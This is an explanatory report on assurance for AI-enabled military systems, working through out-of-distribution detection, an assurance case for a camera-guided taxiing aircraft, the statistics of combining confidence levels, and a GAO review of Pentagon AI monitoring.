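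Detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't learnable in general when they can overlap with familiar ones. The remounted camera is such a case, and no detector that receives only pictures can detect the change.

Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard fully connected networks, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, a large enough sample then contains nearly every familiar input, and the detector can flag the rest. The number of possible taxiing pictures is finite, but at about 10^520,000 it is far too large for a sample to cover in practice. A detector therefore has to guess which of the pictures it has never seen are familiar.

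The theory also shows that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, so a monitor for a taxiing aircraft could probably learn to flag pictures taken inside a hangar. A thin layer of slush on the taxiway would probably be harder to flag, because those images look much more like the training images. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations.

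Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a less pessimistic result by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the required sample size vary from case to case, and several problems that were impossible under the stricter definition, which requires one sample size to suffice in every case, become learnable. This helps explain why detectors often work reasonably well, but it is less useful to a team that needs to know whether its existing data are enough for a condition it hasn't met.

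### An assurance case for the taxiing aircraft

An assurance case combines these pieces of evidence into one argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and the research organization MITRE, sets out a version for military systems. Its top-level claim covers the system "while operating within its defined scope" and depends on continued oversight, since both the system and its surroundings can change.

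Suppose GPS is jammed, so the taxiing aircraft's position estimate comes from the camera. The claim in a short assurance case might be that fewer than 2% of runs at a particular airfield end off the pavement. Four pieces of evidence support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | If it snows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope, at most 1.5% of runs fail | Test: 200 random runs without a failure | A1: use has the same mix of conditions as the test | No test run had snow |
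| After a halt command, the plane stops on the pavement | Proof about the halting rule | A2: the brakes work as modeled, and the position error is at most 1.5 m | The brakes are weaker |
| The position error stays within 1.5 m for a whole run | Conformal interval from 99 recorded runs, with 95% average coverage | A3: the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones | The line was visible in every recorded run |
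| The monitor catches at least 90% of outside conditions | Monitor test: 29 unfamiliar conditions, all caught | A4: new unfamiliar conditions resemble those 29 | Snow was not among the 29 |

On a dry day, the interval provides the 1.5 meters that the proof requires, and the proof shows that a halt command is enough once the monitor has raised an alarm.

On a snowy day all four assumptions can fail at once. Snow hides the line from the camera, the calibration data contain no such pictures, and the monitor may not flag them as unfamiliar. If the monitor does order a halt, the brakes may slow the plane at only 0.4 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². The plane would then drift 5.4 meters sideways while stopping instead of 2.2, and could end up 11 meters from the centerline, about 3 meters past the edge. A simulation can leave out this link between vision and braking. In an emergency-braking simulation that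 Koutsoukos used, rain changes the pictures but not the behavior of the car, though on a real road it would change both.

The assurance case has a weakness even without snow. The plane needs to halt mainly in unfamiliar conditions, but the evidence that its position estimate is good enough for halting comes from familiar ones. Using GPS for the halting rule would fix this, because the satellite signal doesn't depend on what the runway looks like. Jamming would then disrupt the position estimate but not the camera or the brakes. An argument is stronger when its assumptions don't all fail at the same time, though an opponent could still jam GPS on a snowy day.

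### Why the confidence levels can't be multiplied

Multiplying the percentages in such an assurance case usually gives a meaningless number, because they describe different things. The test's 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound, the interval's 95% is its coverage averaged over calibration sets and new runs, and the proof has no percentage.

Confidence levels of the same kind can be combined by adding their chances of error. Suppose the 1.5% failure rate comes from 200 clean test runs, the 5% share of outside conditions from 59 sampled runs that all stayed inside the envelope, and the 10% miss rate from the 29 caught conditions, each as an upper bound at 95% confidence. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so all three hold together with at least 85% confidence. To have 95% confidence overall, the team must compute each bound at about 98.3%. This raises the three bounds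 to 2.0%, 6.7% and 13.2%, and the bound on the total failure rate from 1.9% to 2.8%. Multiplying the three 95% confidence levels would give 85.7%, nearly the same, but this is valid only if the errors are independent.

Multiplying failure rates causes much larger errors when engineers do it for layers of protection. If the network goes badly wrong in 2% of runs and the monitor gives no warning in 10%, multiplying the rates yields 0.2% for both happening together. If snow causes both, the true figure could be as high as 2%. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and a network and a monitor trained on the same pictures probably do too.

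Multiplying can also be too pessimistic. If each of the four assumptions in the table has a 90% chance of holding, their product is 66%. But if the only threat to them is a 10% chance of deployment to a snowy base, which would break all four, the probability that they all hold is 90%. More clean runs in dry weather cannot then raise confidence in the claim above 90%, whatever confidence level the formulas give.

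### Keeping the case up to date

The assurance case can also go out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes updating it along with the system, using results from verification and runtime monitoring. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* does something similar for the taxiing aircraft, using safety measurements from operations to revise its risk assessment.

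Suppose the assurance case allows for outside conditions in 5% of runs, but the monitor halts the plane in 12 of the first 100 runs for outside conditions that investigators confirm were real. If the true share were 5%, 12 or more such runs in 100 would occur less than once in 200 times. Raising the share to 12% raises the estimated failure rate to 2.5%, so the claim that it is below 2% no longer holds. The record includes only conditions that the monitor caught or that ended in a visible failure, so it can easily show that 5% is too low but not that it's high enough.

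Asaadi and colleagues built a component that estimates during use how likely an aircraft is to keep meeting its requirements. They note that the estimate's validity depends partly on the data and statistical methods behind it. A monitor's confidence estimate therefore needs its own assurance case.

Neema's briefing illustrated DARPA's ambitious targets for this work. Monitors would use less than 10% of a system's computing resources by the third phase, and assurance cases would combine 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence. The usual 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials would be cut by a factor of 1,000, to between 10 and 100. By the zero-failure rule, 100 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at only about 3%, so any stronger claim would depend on the proofs, the simulations and their assumptions.

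### What military projects plan after fielding

Few public records show whether military projects monitor their systems in service. The best recent one is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026. Its survey, which ran from June to August 2025, asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the other three answered "don't know". Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring.

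GAO cautions that ten cases can't show how common these answers are among the 378 AI projects the department had counted by February 2026, a total that officials thought was probably too low. Even if the ten had been a random sample, seven out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 35% to 93% of projects. The answers also describe plans, and "continuous monitoring" can mean anything from a monthly accuracy report to an automatic switch like the one on the taxiing aircraft. A monthly report can reveal that a model has drifted, but it can't intervene while the system is operating.

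The tenets come from a 2021 memo, not a department instruction, the GAO official who directed the review told NPR in a story that KJZZ carried. The office that helps projects follow them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and a council for sharing solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department said that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that gap. In April 2026 the department still had 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI to finish. It agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22.
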